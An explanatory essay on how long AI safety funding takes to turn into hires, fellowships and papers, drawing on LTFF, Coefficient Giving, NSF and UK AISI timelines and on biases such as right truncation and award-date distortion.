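# How long AI safety funding takes to show up in hires, fellowships and publications

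## Why the delay between funding and results matters for dating growth

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially systems more capable than today's. Philanthropists have paid for much of it. In 2014 two institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did almost all of the work and spent $1.75 million between them, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early attempt to measure the field by its budgets. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, and spending had reached perhaps $6.6 million.

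The field grew visibly in 2023, but some of that year's new hires, fellowships and papers may trace back to funding sought before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023. A researcher who started work in spring 2023 may have applied for the money in spring 2022, and a paper published in summer 2023 may have come from a 2021 grant.

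The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made mostly small grants to individuals and young projects, provides one of the few counts that cover the periods before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Its managers, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reported an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in 2023 up to the time of writing. The number roughly doubled between late 2021 and 2022, although ChatGPT was public for only one month of 2022, and then rose by about another 30%. The fund also supported work on other long-term risks, so the count is not limited to AI safety. Applications are also only requests for money, and any resulting research would have come later.

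### The chain of stages

A result that depends on a grant normally passes through seven stages. Somebody applies for money, the funder decides, and the money arrives. The grantee then hires a researcher, or a fellowship or doctoral programme admits one. The researcher does the research, and the authors post a preprint, a version of the paper that no journal or conference has yet reviewed. The last stage is peer-reviewed publication, if the authors seek it and reviewers accept the paper.

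Each stage between funding and publication has its own schedule, controlled by different people. Some funders take applications all year, and others only in rounds with a deadline. How quickly they decide depends on how much time their staff have. How quickly the money arrives depends on lawyers and the kind of recipient; *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* allowed several months for money to pass through university bureaucracies. Hiring depends on who is available and how soon they can leave their current jobs, while doctoral programmes typically admit students once a year. The same article noted that new grants to research centres would add less to the field's spending in 2017 if the centres hired slowly. Researchers can post a preprint the day they finish it, but conferences review papers on their own schedules.

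Some of these delays depend on fixed dates, so time saved or lost at one stage does not always change the total by the same amount. If a funder pays three weeks faster, a student whose programme starts in the autumn still starts in the autumn. But a three-week delay can become a year's delay if the grantee misses the admissions deadline.

Plenty of output also skips stages. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, explains in *Grantmaking Process* that its staff find most grantees themselves, so many of its grants begin without an application. Renewal grants often pay people who are already in their jobs, so nobody has to be recruited. A company that pays for its own safety team doesn't need a grant, and neither do established researchers who change topic on their existing salaries. Those researchers can begin the week after a product launch, and the only delays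 are the time it takes to do the research and publish it. Some research skips formal publication. One LTFF grant covered half of the researcher Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years, and the fund's report on it cites public blog posts as the result. Occasionally, people do the work before the money for it comes through.

Any one year's output therefore includes both work that took the long route through a funder and work that took a shorter route. The shorter route was quick enough that work begun after ChatGPT's release could still be finished in 2023. Estimating the size of each share requires evidence beyond publication dates.

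### Who pays

Six kinds of funder account for most of the money that this question concerns.

- Open Philanthropy was the name, until November 2025, of the body that is now Coefficient Giving; it directs mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and in Coefficient Giving (2025) it dates its own start in AI safety to 2015, "seven years before ChatGPT".
- The LTFF began in 2017, when few others made grants in the area, as its managers recall in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*; its parent organisation launched a successor in August 2026, the date in EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026).
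- The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of recommenders to assess applications in rounds, and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn supplies the money, an estimated $20 million to $40 million in 2026.
- The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and made grants for less than nine months before the exchange collapsed.
- Governments pay for research and doctoral places through science agencies such as the US National Science Foundation.
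- AI companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, employ safety researchers directly.

Company spending is the hardest to date. A foundation's grant leaves a public record that gives the month, but a company's decision to enlarge a team usually leaves none. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* bases its estimate of company spending on researchers' answers about how many people in industry worked on safety, multiplied by a very rough $300,000 per person. That gives a yearly total but doesn't show when companies decided to spend the money.

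The end of the FTX Future Fund, a large source of money for the field, also makes growth in 2023 harder to date. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the Fund's staff had resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before the article appeared. ChatGPT came out twenty days after the resignations and brought the field a great deal of public attention. The LTFF became more selective at the end of 2022 because less money was available for its kind of project, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard. An analyst who misjudges the delay by even a few months can confuse the effects of reduced funding with those of increased interest.

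### Decision, award and payment

A single grant has at least three dates, and they can lie months apart.

The decision date is the day the funder commits internally, and funders rarely publish it. At Coefficient Giving the nearest equivalent is "conditional approval", when senior staff agree to recommend the grant. The commitment is not yet legally binding, because a separate body that holds the money must still do its own checks and approve the payment, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone on to receive funding. The decision date is therefore the one to use when judging whether a grant could have been a reaction to ChatGPT, though the date the investigation began is even better.

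The award date in a public grants database is usually the only date an outsider can get for a grant, and it is imprecise. The *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, gives only the month and year of each award. For example, it lists a $70,000 grant for work on risks from advanced AI under July 2021. Open Philanthropy's own pages also gave the award date as a month and year, as in *William & Mary — AidData*, which describes a June 2024 contract in a different field. The label doesn't show whether the grant was approved or paid in that month. For most purposes, an uncertainty of a month or two matters little, but a grant with an award date of December 2022 or January 2023 could have been approved either before or after the launch of ChatGPT.

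The public usually learns of a grant some time after its award date. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, an entry typically goes up within a few months of the grant, and some entries combine several similar grants. According to an older version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, a backlog or a grantee's request can delay publication, and a small number of grants never appear. A copy of the database downloaded in January will therefore probably lack some grants from the previous autumn.

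The payment date is the day the money reaches the grantee, which may not be soon after approval. When Bergal and colleagues published their report, the LTFF had approved but not yet paid $220,000 for a year's research by Alexander Turner, who works on how AI systems acquire their goals. Over the sixteen months to April 2023, the fund recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million, a difference of about 6%. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, some recommendations may never become grants if Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to complete.

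Some grants have a decision date but no payment date because they are never paid. The FTX Future Fund's staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, wrote in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. The fund's total commitments in 2022 therefore overstate the work its money could have produced in 2023. Estimating by how much would require knowing which grantees were paid and which of the others found another funder.

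### How long, at least and typically

The minimum delay is the shortest time in which a decision could produce a given kind of output. It is much longer for a peer-reviewed paper than for a new hire. If a paper from a new grant takes at least a certain number of months, then a paper that appeared sooner than that after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 cannot have come from a grant that the launch prompted. ChatGPT might still have prompted the paper by a shorter route, for instance because its authors dropped another project. A paper that appeared later than the minimum is only a possible response to the launch, since most projects take longer than the fastest one.

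Going further requires the delay distribution, which is the spread of times from a funding decision to its results. The average delay is not enough. If half of a funder's grants produce results in six months and the other half in three years, the average is 21 months, when none of the grants produce results.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* gives a rough schedule for how grantees spent the research grants that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded in 2015. It assumes that they spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. On these figures, dating the money by award would place all of it in 2015, before any of the work it paid for, and nearly two thirds was still unspent at the end of 2016. The percentages come from aggregate figures and will be wrong for individual grants, as the article notes. They also cover only spending, and papers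 would follow later.

### People employed and papers published

"Growth" can refer to the number of people in the field or to what they produce. The number of people employed at a given moment is a stock, usually estimated in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working time. The number of papers published in a year is a flow, which can only be measured over a period.

The same grant affects headcount and publications at different times. When a funder pays for new posts, headcount rises on the day people start and stays up only as long as somebody keeps paying them. Papers begin to appear later and continue for a while after the grant runs out, as authors finish drafts and reviewers send in reports. Renewals can also mislead, because they add to the year's grant total without adding to headcount.

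Headcounts can also mislead about timing. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimated from anecdotal information that Google DeepMind's technical safety group had three to four FTE at the end of 2016, and noted that most of them had only just arrived. A year-end headcount includes them in 2016, although they did nearly all their work there in later years. Several well-known researchers had also moved from nonprofit institutes to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised industry headcount and spending but added nobody to the field.

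An invented example shows what happens when an analyst ignores a one-year delay. A field has a single funder, and each researcher writes one paper a year, which comes out the following year. The funder has been paying ten researchers for some time. At the start of year 2, for reasons of its own, it doubles the number to twenty. In the last month of year 2, a company launches a product that makes the subject famous, and the funder responds by paying thirty researchers from the start of year 3.

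| Year | Researchers at work | Papers published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 |

The twenty papers published in year 3 all report work from year 2, by researchers the funder had decided to pay before the product existed. But the analyst sees the number of papers double directly after the launch and credits the launch. What the launch did in year 3 was bring in ten more people, whose papers come out in year 4. By then headcount is flat and the launch is more than a year old. Because the analyst still matches each year's papers to that year's events, he or she looks for their cause in year 4.

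## From application to payment

In the invented example, the funder paid its researchers as soon as it decided to fund them. Real funders take weeks or months to evaluate a request, approve it and send the money, and a few have published figures for this part of the delay. Some of those figures are measurements, while others are targets or descriptions of what is usual. A busy funder can miss a target by a long way.

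### Evaluation and payment at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving divides its work on a grant into five stages. First, a staff member, called the investigator, talks to a possible grantee and checks whether senior colleagues are interested. Investigators sometimes skip this stage, most often for renewals and open-call proposals. In the second stage, the investigation, the investigator and the grantee go through the plans, the budget and the likely difficulties. This typically takes 1–3 months, or 4–6 months for complex and multi-year commitments. The third stage, conditional approval, is the nearest thing to a decision date and often takes another 1–2 weeks. In the fourth, formal approval, the grants team collects the paperwork, a partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation makes its legal checks, and the money goes out. The fifth stage is follow-up.

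An older description by Open Philanthropy gave a wider range for the investigation, which could take anywhere from a week or less if the grant was small, the project was urgent or the organisation was already familiar, to 6–9 months or more if the project was large or complicated. Both versions describe what staff consider normal and don't report measured investigation times.

For the last step, the funder did measure. It published the median number of days from formal approval to payment for grants in 2023 and 2024:

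| Recipient | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US nonprofits, excluding universities | 25 | 22 |
| US universities | 52 (all universities) | 50 |
| International nonprofits, excluding universities | 47 (all international recipients) | 40 |
| International universities | no separate figure | 76 |
| Individuals | 23 | 22 |

Payment to universities took more than twice as long as payment to US nonprofits or individuals. For international recipients, the apparent improvement from 47 to 40 days may only reflect a change in categories, because the 2023 figures don't separate foreign universities from foreign nonprofits. The medians also cover every cause the funder supports, from farm animal welfare to global health. Open Philanthropy earlier described especially complicated cases as taking 3–6 months or more.

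It is not entirely clear which date Coefficient Giving's medians start from. They are described as running from "Stage 3" to payment, and Stage 3 is conditional approval in the current five-stage description. The label is probably left over from an older version with fewer stages, in which Stage 3 was formal approval. The heading of the 2024 chart supports that reading, since it gives formal approval as the starting point. If that is right, the medians run roughly from the decision date to the payment date. Otherwise they also include a week or two of internal discussion.

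Adding the stages together gives only a rough total, because the medians of separate stages don't add up to the median of the whole. If Open Philanthropy had begun investigating a grant the day ChatGPT launched, 30 November 2022, and had kept to its usual times and the 2024 payment medians, a US nonprofit would have received an ordinary grant between late January and early April 2023. A foreign university with a complex project would have waited until between late June and the end of August. A small, urgent grant to an individual, with a one-week investigation, could have gone out by mid-January. A funder could therefore have reacted to ChatGPT quickly enough to affect 2023, provided that someone on its staff was free to start at once.

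### The 2025 call for technical research

Open calls add time for applicants to write. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy invited applications in 21 areas of technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks. It advised invited applicants to submit a full proposal within six weeks and aimed to decide about two months after receiving it. Legal checks and payment followed the decision.

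If everybody kept to this schedule, a researcher who sent the 300 words on the closing date, 15 April 2025, would have heard back by 29 April, sent a proposal by 10 June and had a decision around 10 August. If payment then took the 2024 median time for US universities, the money would have arrived at the end of September, five and a half months after the first message. Researchers with simpler needs might have waited less, because Open Philanthropy expected to speed up some decisions on research expenses, such as the cost of using commercial AI models.

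There is little evidence on what happened. After the closing date, Open Philanthropy warned that it would answer late expressions of interest more slowly than normal, because most of its staff had moved on to other stages of the project. It also dropped its 15 July deadline for full proposals to spread out submissions, and kept considering proposals into August and September. Its standard for acceptance rose over that time, so applicants who took longer faced worse odds as well as a later answer.

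According to the launch post, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, the call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, and people could apply even if they were unsure that their project fitted. By November 2025 the funder, now renamed Coefficient Giving, was looking for more staff. It explained in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), that the team had only three grantmakers and had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. The team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to exceed $130 million in 2025. In a later listing, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the research training programme MATS puts the 2025 total above $150 million.

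Those totals more than tripled in a year, but they cover everything the team funded, including general support for existing organisations. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how many grants came out of the call or how long each decision took, so it is unclear whether applicants heard back in two weeks and had decisions in two months, as planned.

### Queues and rounds at the Long-Term Future Fund

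The LTFF has released response times as well as counts, so its data are more informative about waiting. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received roughly four times as many applications (878) and made almost eight times as many grants (263), worth about $9.1 million.

The fund's staffing did not grow to match. Its managers generally worked 3–10 hours a week alongside their main jobs, several left during the period, and the parent organisation, EA Funds, had one full-time employee. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF from February 2021, had to assign applications, track deadlines and give a second opinion on most decisions, and she came to see herself as a bottleneck. The FTX collapse then brought more applicants and made each decision harder.

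The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, while the mean over its whole history was 54 days. The different periods may explain part of the gap, but a few very slow cases would be enough to produce it. If nine applicants wait 29 days for a response and one waits 279, the median is 29 days and the mean is 54. Bergal acknowledged that the fund had taken a very long time over a small number of applications and called the mean very unstable.

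Both figures are response times that combine rejections with acceptances, and only acceptances lead to research, so neither is quite right for dating research. If a fund rejects hopeless applications within days, its median can be short even though successful applicants wait much longer. This effect may have been small at the LTFF, where at one point fewer than 10% of a month's applications were obvious rejections, but the fund has not published separate times for acceptances and rejections.

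When a queue stays about the same length, the average wait in months equals the number of applications in it divided by the number that arrive each month. At one time the LTFF had more than 100 applications in progress. With 90 arriving each month, as in 2023, the average wait would be a little over a month. If applications arrive faster than the managers can decide on them, the queue grows and each new applicant waits longer than the last.

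After Bergal became chair, the LTFF also switched from three funding rounds a year to rolling applications, which people could send at any time. This removed the wait for a deadline. When deadlines are four months apart, someone who is ready to apply on a random day waits two months on average, and up to four, before the fund starts to evaluate the application.

Switching from fixed rounds to year-round applications can get applicants an answer sooner even if the fund's response time, measured from the start of evaluation, gets longer. Suppose a fund with three rounds a year answers everyone 30 days after each deadline. A person who is ready to apply on a random day waits about 91 days on average, including 61 days before the deadline. If the fund then accepts applications all year and takes 54 days to answer, its response time rises by 24 days, but the applicant gets an answer about 37 days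 sooner.

Bergal thought rolling applications made an overloaded fund less reliable. Part-time managers had previously been able to set aside a busy stretch for each round, but now they had to work steady hours and keep track of many separate deadlines. She still thought the change had increased the fund's impact considerably, because it brought in projects that other funders could not have supported in time.

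The switch makes application counts a less reliable sign of interest in AI safety. The LTFF received about 18 applications a month in 2020 and 35 a month in the second half of 2021, so the number had nearly doubled well before ChatGPT. Bergal considered herself the person most responsible for the increase in applications while she was chair. Some of the growth therefore came from making it easier to apply, and treating all of it as new interest would overestimate that interest.

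### Why recent applications seem to move quickly

The response times that EA Funds once gave for recent applications to all its funds illustrate right truncation, a bias that makes delays look too short when a count of recent cases includes only those that have already finished. Anyone who applied within the last 30 days and already has an answer must have waited less than 30 days, while applicants who will wait three months are left out of the count because they don't have an answer yet.

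EA Funds kept unfinished applications in its figures, but this removes only part of the bias, since nobody knows how long those applicants will wait. One way to include them is to count each wait as if it ended today. Suppose a fund receives a steady stream of applications and answers half after 10 days and half after 60, so the true average wait is 35 days. The last column below shows the averages this hypothetical fund would report with this method.

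| Applications received in the last | EA Funds, mean days | EA Funds, median days | Invented fund, mean days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| 60 days | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 days | 25 | 20 | 25 |

The invented fund's speed never changes, but its reported average doubles as the period gets longer, and even the 90-day figure is ten days too low. Leaving out the unanswered applications would increase the error, giving an average of 10 days for both of the shorter periods, because none of the slow cases could have finished. The similarity between the two sets of means shows that the rise from 14 to 25 days is what one would expect from truncation alone. It doesn't prove that EA Funds' true average was 35 days, since other patterns of waiting would give similar numbers.

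EA Funds checked how much its figures changed if it counted only finished or only unfinished applications, and generally found a difference of 0–10 days. Ten days is a lot when the median is 20. A reader of the figures proposed a better method, which is to use only applications at least three months old, state how many still have no answer, and give several percentiles, including the 95th, to show the slow cases. Any study of recent grants and the papers that came out of them has the same problem, but misses many more outcomes because the delays run to years.

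### Waiting for a grantmaker

All these timelines start when an application arrives or an investigation begins. Before that, the funder needs someone with the time and knowledge to evaluate the project, and waiting for that person can take longer than the evaluation.

Staff turnover disrupted Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme in 2021 and 2022. By 2020 or 2021, Nick Beckstead ran the programme with two colleagues, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey, and Bergal gave it half her time. Beckstead, Olsson and Dewey all left for other roles in 2021. For a while nobody was in overall charge. A senior leader handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, until both moved to other work. Ajeya Cotra began making grants in the autumn of 2022, but almost immediately had to work full-time on emergency grants to people who had lost FTX money. She began running a more normal programme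 in about late January 2023.

Cotra estimated in autumn 2023 that Open Philanthropy had recommended around $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and that she had recommended a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought the total could easily double or more if she had more people to evaluate grants, which suggests that staff time limited the programme's spending more than money did. But spending did not closely track staff numbers, since both years' totals were considerably larger than those of the several years before, when the programme had more staff.

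A shortage of this kind can make old demand look new. A researcher might have been ready to start in early 2022, but nobody had time to evaluate the proposal until spring 2023. The decision and award dates would both fall after ChatGPT's release, even though the project and the funder's willingness to pay for such work predate it. The reverse error is also possible, since an idea from December 2022 might have waited until 2024 for a decision.

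Hiring more grantmakers takes time as well. Applications for the jobs Coefficient Giving advertised in 2025 closed on 24 November. The funder planned a paid test between mid-December and mid-January, interviews in late January or early February, and offers in February 2026. If a new hire started in April and began investigating a first grant at once, then at the usual speeds the money would reach a US nonprofit between June and August, seven to nine months after the deadline.

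Grantmakers were still in short supply in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving. Its author expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that with one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Some existing grantees were waiting for renewals or expansions that nobody would have time to consider soon. The funder had also closed a call for proposals so that its staff could look for people to found new organisations, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

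A commenter on the post doubted that the constraint was so firm. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily to investigate for a month or two, then gives millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. He named five that could each use another $10 million. The author replied that an organisation may have a budget gap because it wants a wider mix of funders, or because its extra plans fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. On this view, the funder could spend faster only by accepting weaker grants or knowing less about them. That seems plausible, although the author was trying to recruit people and so had an obvious reason to stress the shortage. Whatever the cause, a decision on money that donors have already set aside can take a year, so the disagreement makes little difference to estimates of timing.

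Grant size also affects how much money a given number of staff can distribute. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of the field's funders, records $400 million in 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, with 70 full-time equivalent staff. The average grant was about $1.8 million. The LTFF's average grant in 2022–23 was about $35,000, and it made more grants in a year than Coefficient Giving but distributed a small fraction of the money.

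### Two government calls

Government agencies publish more of their dates, so readers can compare plans with events. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures joined the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in a programme on the safety of systems that use machine learning. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) appeared on 27 February 2023, with deadlines for full proposals on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. The partners planned to spend $10 million in each of two budget years.

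NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October, 158 days after the first deadline. Some work had already begun by then. Arizona State University lists a start date of 1 October 2023 for *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, and a University of Pennsylvania team also began work that month, according to the ASSET Center's *Faculty from ASSET and GRASP awarded inaugural grants*. The first known start came about seven months after the call was published. Researchers who missed the May deadline had to wait almost eight months for the next one.

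NSF listed 11 projects, which shared $10.9 million. One, at Harvard, concerned safeguards for generative AI such as ChatGPT, so at least some applicants had the new products in mind. But the call appeared only 89 days after ChatGPT's launch, and a federal agency and two philanthropic bodies would have had to agree on its terms before then. The funders may therefore have conceived the programme before the launch, even if some projects responded to ChatGPT. Teams that started in October had three months to affect the publications of 2023.

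The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and funds research on them, planned to move faster. Its *How to apply* (2025) gives the timetable for the first round of the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as their developers intend. Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. AISI planned to choose a shortlist one week later, give those applicants four weeks to complete a full proposal with help from an assigned adviser, and tell them its decisions between 5 and 19 November, 14 to 16 weeks after applications opened.

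AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 2026). The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), about three months after decisions were due and almost seven months after the launch.

AISI may have spent those three months waiting to announce the awards rather than deciding on them. Elsewhere it describes the grants as awarded in 2025, which suggests that many applicants knew their result before the public did. The announcement came on the last day of an international AI summit and included new money from OpenAI and other partners, so the government may have had reasons to delay it. Anyone relying only on the press release would date the awards to February 2026 and could be wrong by three months.

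The Alignment Project also reverses the usual order by paying for work after it is done. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their progress, and considers an advance only in exceptional circumstances. Grantees must cover the first weeks from other funds, which is usually easier for a university than for an independent researcher. The payment date for these grants is therefore a poor guide to when the research began.

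### What an award date hides

The total awarded in a year can differ widely from the work done that year, as it did with the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, and longer grants widen the gap. The Arizona State project received $750,000 for four years, from October 2023 to September 2027. Counting by award date puts the full amount in 2023, but if the team spends evenly, only about $47,000, or 6%, pays for work done that year.

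Larger grants distort the monthly totals more. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. If the full amount were recorded under a single month, funding would appear to jump and then fall to nothing for two years, though the laboratory would be paying salaries throughout. Spreading each grant over its term is more accurate, as long as the record states the term.

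Funders can also change the amount after the award. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces an Open Philanthropy entry for a programme that trains people for technical safety jobs. The entry is dated January 2025 and lists about $1.04 million, with a note that the funder updated the amount in May 2025, so the May decision appears under the January date. Similarly, entries that group several similar grants give one date for several decisions.

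Missing grants are harder to correct for. Coefficient Giving keeps a few private, for instance when publicity could put the grantee at risk. The LTFF stopped requiring its grantees to accept public reporting while Bergal was chair, so an unknown share of its grants never appears publicly. That change came as the number of grants was rising quickly, so a count of the LTFF's public grants would understate growth across those years.

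Late entries leave the newest months least complete. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, updated its public list on 22 July 2025, but the list still lacked four grants it had already made that year. As with response times, analysts can leave out the last several months or return later for a fuller copy.

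## From payment to people at work

Once the money for a new post arrives, the employer has to define the job, advertise it, choose a candidate and make an offer. The candidate may need a visa or have to serve a notice period, and may then need months of training. Few AI safety organisations have published dates for the whole sequence, so the evidence comes mostly from individual hiring rounds.

### The steps of a hire

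Deciding what a job should involve can take longer than hiring someone to do it. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session about jobs there, its head of AI governance grantmaking said he had put off hiring for several years because his strategy kept changing and he feared hiring people for roles that might disappear. By 2022 he had far more work than time and began recruiting anyway. By October 2023 three people had recently joined him, and he regretted not having started by 2021. These hires would count towards the field's growth in 2023, although his workload in 2022 had prompted him to recruit them.

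Open Philanthropy often took 2–3 months to choose among applicants after they applied, because its recruiters wanted evidence from several tests and interviews. Some rounds ended without a hire. Two staff members with experience of several rounds thought that without the top few applicants, they would have hired far fewer people or nobody. When a round fails, the post stays empty and the money stays unspent until the next round.

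A hiring round can last most of a year if the employer wants to watch people work first. Luke Muehlhauser, in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, describes one that Open Philanthropy announced in February 2018. Applicants went through a CV screen, three remote tests and an interview, and 12 of them began a three-month paid trial in September. By December, Open Philanthropy had hired five people, one based on the tests and four after the trial. It called the programme a full-year effort.

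Those analysts were to work across all the funder's causes, and nearly everyone on the trial evaluated its farm animal welfare grants, so the hiring round was not typical of AI safety research. It does show that a start date can be ambiguous, because 12 people were drawing salaries on the trial in October 2018 but eight of them did not get a permanent job.

The published guidance on the weeks between an offer and a start date is about hiring in general, not AI safety. The Home Office, a British ministry, warns its applicants in *Interviews and clearance* that checks on a successful candidate can take several weeks, and tells those who have jobs not to resign until the checks are complete. Their notice period therefore starts after the checks and adds to the wait.

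Visas can add to the wait. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's applicants in 2018, and 30% of the 58 who did best on its tests, would have needed one to work in the United States. Muehlhauser recalls that getting visas was fairly difficult that year, though he doesn't say how long it took.

Senior people may take longer to arrive. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, left in December 2023 to join AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. He officially started in April 2024, as he recalls in *Reflections on AISI*. He spent part of the four months travelling with his family, so some of the gap was avoidable. The institute's chair announced the appointment on 5 February in a progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). Dating the hire by that announcement would put Irving's start about two months too early.

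Estimates of how long recruits take to start doing useful work range from no time to several years. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) was written by someone who ran hiring at Apollo Research, which tests AI models. He found that many of the best candidates could contribute from their first day, while employers in other industries expect to spend the first couple of months training people. He partly credited programmes such as MATS. The training still takes time, but it happens before the hire and often at another organisation's expense.

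Open Philanthropy's experience in 2018 was very different, because much of the work was new even to the people hiring for it. In most cases Muehlhauser and his colleagues couldn't tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial, and he thought finishing proper training materials could take years. Karnofsky explained in *Hi, I’m Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy* that he was hiring analysts more to have a strong team several years later than to make better grants in the next couple of years.

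### Renewals, expansions and new teams

A renewal skips all these steps and lets people stay in their jobs when the old grant runs out, but it can still come too late. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* warned that a round of academic grants would end in 2018 and might leave a gap in funding. It also said that researchers trained on Future of Life Institute grants might become available to larger centres as their projects closed in 2017, which would fill posts without enlarging the field.

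An established organisation that wants to expand already has managers and a payroll, but it still has to find people. Ajeya Cotra began recruiting privately for Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team in early 2023, and her first recruit started around the beginning of October, about seven to nine months later. Open Philanthropy was using its own money, so none of that time was spent waiting for a grant.

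Small teams can grow quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, records that the funder Longview Philanthropy went from 4 to 10 grantmakers in a year. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. The review suggests that faster growth would have hurt quality, but labels this a guess.

One new research team came together in about four months. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, applied to AISI's Alignment Project for money to hire researchers and began recruiting once AISI approved the grant. Andrew Draganov, the research lead, paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, then graded the proposals without seeing the names. He thought he could have judged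 research ability about as well from this test and the applicants' references alone as he did from the full process.

The result was a team of eight, including seven researchers recruited to start together. Arcadia already worked with AISI and had run a research programme for years, so it didn't have to set up an organisation before hiring. A new group would probably take longer. Draganov and Robertson don't say when AISI approved the grant, so the delay from decision to start may have been more than four months. At the end of that time the team was still advertising for a programme manager and someone to run communications and operations.

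### Government institutes and AI companies

AISI had money before it had researchers. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* reported that its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, would start with £100 million. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth recalled that the government department responsible employed one AI researcher when he arrived as chair in June 2023. He and that researcher were recruiting by July. His second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, announced that the research team had tripled in capacity. By 5 February 2024 the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers, and by May it had more than 30.

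That works out at almost three people a month until February and just over two a month afterwards. Computer Weekly reported that the Taskforce found it hardest to persuade leading researchers to join the government, because it could not match what companies paid them. The Taskforce's overall funding was not the main obstacle.

Some early recruits also left. David Krueger returned to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October 2023, agreed with the institute to collaborate in other ways. Even so, the Taskforce demonstrated some of its work at an international summit in November 2023, about four months after hiring began, and published its first technical results the following May. AISI has since recruited more than 100 technical staff, so most of its growth came after 2023.

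AI companies publish much less about their hiring. John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He found that companies largely use their own engineers, who already know the systems, to fill jobs building safety measures into products. These transfers can enlarge a safety team without outside recruitment. Some larger organisations he covered had room for more staff but could not get internal approval to hire them.

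### Why money waits for people

In February 2017, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* forecast that spending would rise to $10.5 million that year as new centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, began to receive grants, but warned that slow hiring would limit the total. It urged people in AI safety to help academic centres recruit and keep good researchers. The warning was reasonable, but like the forecast it rested on very rough guesses about how fast the centres could grow, which had not been checked with the centres themselves.

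The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a British government unit outside AI safety, builds AI tools for the civil service. Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the unit spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. The department in charge blamed the underspending mainly on recruitment delays. In early June the unit had 46 employees, against a promised 70. An estimate based only on the budget would have been more than double that year's actual spending.

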